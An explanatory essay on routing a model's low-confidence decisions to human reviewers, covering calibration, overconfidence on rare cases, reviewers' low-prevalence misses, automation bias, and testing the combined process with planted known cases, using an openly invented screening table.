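A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, its verdicts with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. With calibrated confidence, a threshold of 80% keeps the error rate below 20% on the cases the model decides. But *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) points out that calibration alone doesn't make a threshold useful. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

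When a model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, passing the least confident cases to people can remove most errors. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports an error rate of 7.3% on all 1,218 test prompts, and 2.6% after deferring the least confident fifth. The most confident 427 prompts contained no errors, which by the rule of three suggests an error rate below 0.7%. That bound is too low if someone chose the cut-off because no errors lay above it.

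The next table uses invented numbers for the screening example, with 100 serious reports among 100,000 and five minutes of a reviewer's time for each deferred report.

| Confidence threshold | Reports the model decides | Its errors | Error rate | Serious reports among the errors | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% | 40 | 0 hours |
| 90% | 90,000 | 900 | 1% | 25 | 833 hours |
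| 99% | 70,000 | 140 | 0.2% | 15 | 2,500 hours |
| 99.9% | 40,000 | 20 | 0.05% | 10 | 5,000 hours |

The strictest threshold cuts the error rate by a factor of 60 but the number of missed serious reports by a factor of only four. At that threshold, people read 60% of all reports but still never see ten serious ones. Because a missed serious report counts 500 times as much as a mistake on a routine one, those ten account for nearly all the remaining loss.

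*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* found a similar pattern in medical images of the digestive tract. The model's accuracy rose from 68% on all cases to 85% when it kept only the quarter it was most confident about and deferred the rest. Most of the gain came from recognising healthy tissue. The model still missed 39% of the abnormal cases it kept, compared with 54% of all abnormal cases.

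The quality of the confidence score also determines how much reviewing people must do. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two systems compared using an evaluation method called READY differed in accuracy by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one system and 29.6% with the other. For 100,000 reports, at five minutes per review, the extra reviewing would take 800 hours.

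Lowering the threshold for escalation catches more serious reports but produces more false alarms. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical laboratories, warns that a small loss of specificity can create a lot of manual checking when the condition is rare. In the screening example, wrongly escalating one more routine report in 100 adds 999 false alarms a year, about ten times the number of serious reports. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall, but the models it tested were still useful for deciding which posts people should review first.

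### Confidence on rare cases

Passing cases to people fails when a model is confident about the rare cases it gets wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested eight small open-weight models on diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000. The models ranked the right disease first for at most 4.6% of these patients, while most of them did so for 33–41% of patients with less rare diseases. The models' stated confidence remained far too high on the rarest diseases.

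With so few right answers, even perfect confidence scores wouldn't have been enough. If a model is right on a share p of cases and decides a share c of them, then:

accuracy on decided cases ≤ p / c

If a model is right on 4.3% of patients and decides 10% of cases, passing the rest to people, it can be right on at most 43% of the cases it decides. It reaches that limit only if those cases include every one it would get right. The limit is higher for larger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right on 22.4% of patients when it reasoned before answering, so the limit no longer ruled out high accuracy on the 10% of cases where it was most confident.

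Jiang and colleagues had more success with an older kind of tool, which compares a patient's signs with stored disease profiles. To judge confidence, they used the top disease's lead over the runner-up instead of its score. In the 10% of ultra-rare cases with the largest lead, the tool was right 74–81% of the time. The lead works better because it cancels out anything that raises every disease's score for a given patient. For the same reason, in other ranking tasks it was a poor guide to whether the right answer was on the list at all, which would matter for a report of an entirely new type. The lead also depended on how much information was available, and the tool never marked a case as confident if the patient had only one or two recorded signs.

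More elaborate thresholds have the same weakness. Conformal calibration uses labelled cases to set a threshold meant to keep the error rate within a chosen limit, but in this study the error rate exceeded that limit on diseases absent from those cases.

Models are overconfident outside medicine too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices. The model stated an average confidence of 98.8% on factual questions, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

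Calibration training can make a model less confident when it is wrong. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model made nearly all its errors with high confidence before this training, and most with low confidence afterwards. The share of errors made with confidence above 70% fell by more than a factor of ten. The tests used general question sets, so they don't show whether the improvement extends to types of case that are rare or missing in the calibration data. An organisation that knows of such a type can send every suspected case to a person, whatever the model's confidence.

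### Reviewers who seldom see a serious case

Passing a rare case to a person helps only if that person recognises it. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that it affects trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners as well as students in laboratories. Making people wait before answering didn't eliminate it, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Results on having two people search are mixed.

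Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images contained cancerous cells, the average student missed 51.1% of those images. A majority vote missed slightly more, because voting amplifies whichever answer most people give. Asking several reviewers about a possible serious report therefore helps only if each is more likely than not to recognise it. Specialists would presumably do better than students, but serious reports are also much rarer than the cancerous images were, at one in 1,000 rather than one in ten.

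Deferring to people can also change their judgement. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients with breathing failure, which can have up to three causes at once. For the causes that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians working without AI failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time. This rose to 42% when the AI withheld its prediction and displayed a message that it was deferring to them. Some may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent. Clinicians who had used such tools before showed little of this effect, though the study was too small to establish that difference.

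These mistakes can cancel the benefit of deferral. In the invented table, the model misses 40 serious reports without deferral and 25 with a 90% threshold. Suppose the 10,000 reports it defers include 45 serious ones, of which it would have escalated 30 and missed 15. If reviewers miss a third of the 45, the total missed is still 40 (25 + 15). If the model deferred only its uncertain "routine" verdicts and kept its uncertain escalations, only 15 of those serious reports would go to reviewers. At the same error rate, reviewers would miss 5, for a total of 30.

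Reviewers miss fewer serious cases if they see such cases more often. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students missed fewer of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T and showed them where it was after each answer. Some countries already require airports to project images of weapons onto baggage scans, mainly to train and monitor staff. In Becker's second experiment, which used two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. Planting reports of one danger may therefore do little to help reviewers catch another. The cause of the misses is also unsettled. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes them to lapses of attention, which might call for shorter shifts instead.

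Epping and colleagues tried a related method with 290 users of a medical labelling app. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labelled, and users also got feedback on images with known answers. Raising the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. The researchers also tried keeping the share at 20%, having users give probabilities instead of yes/no answers, and correcting the group's average using the images with known answers. The corrected labels missed about 9% of cancerous cells, compared with 28% for yes/no votes, and had a false alarm rate of about 3%.

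Planted reports can also test the model and its reviewers together. *READY or Not* (2026) argues for this kind of measurement, which counts the outcome of human review towards the system's reliability. An organisation could send 300 known serious reports through the whole process and count how many get the right verdict. But planting them all at once would make serious reports unusually common, which might make reviewers more alert than normal. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* gives the same warning about its own results. Spreading the 300 over a year among the 10,000 deferred reports would still raise the share of serious ones from about 0.5% to 3%, so the measured miss rate would apply only while the organisation kept planting them.
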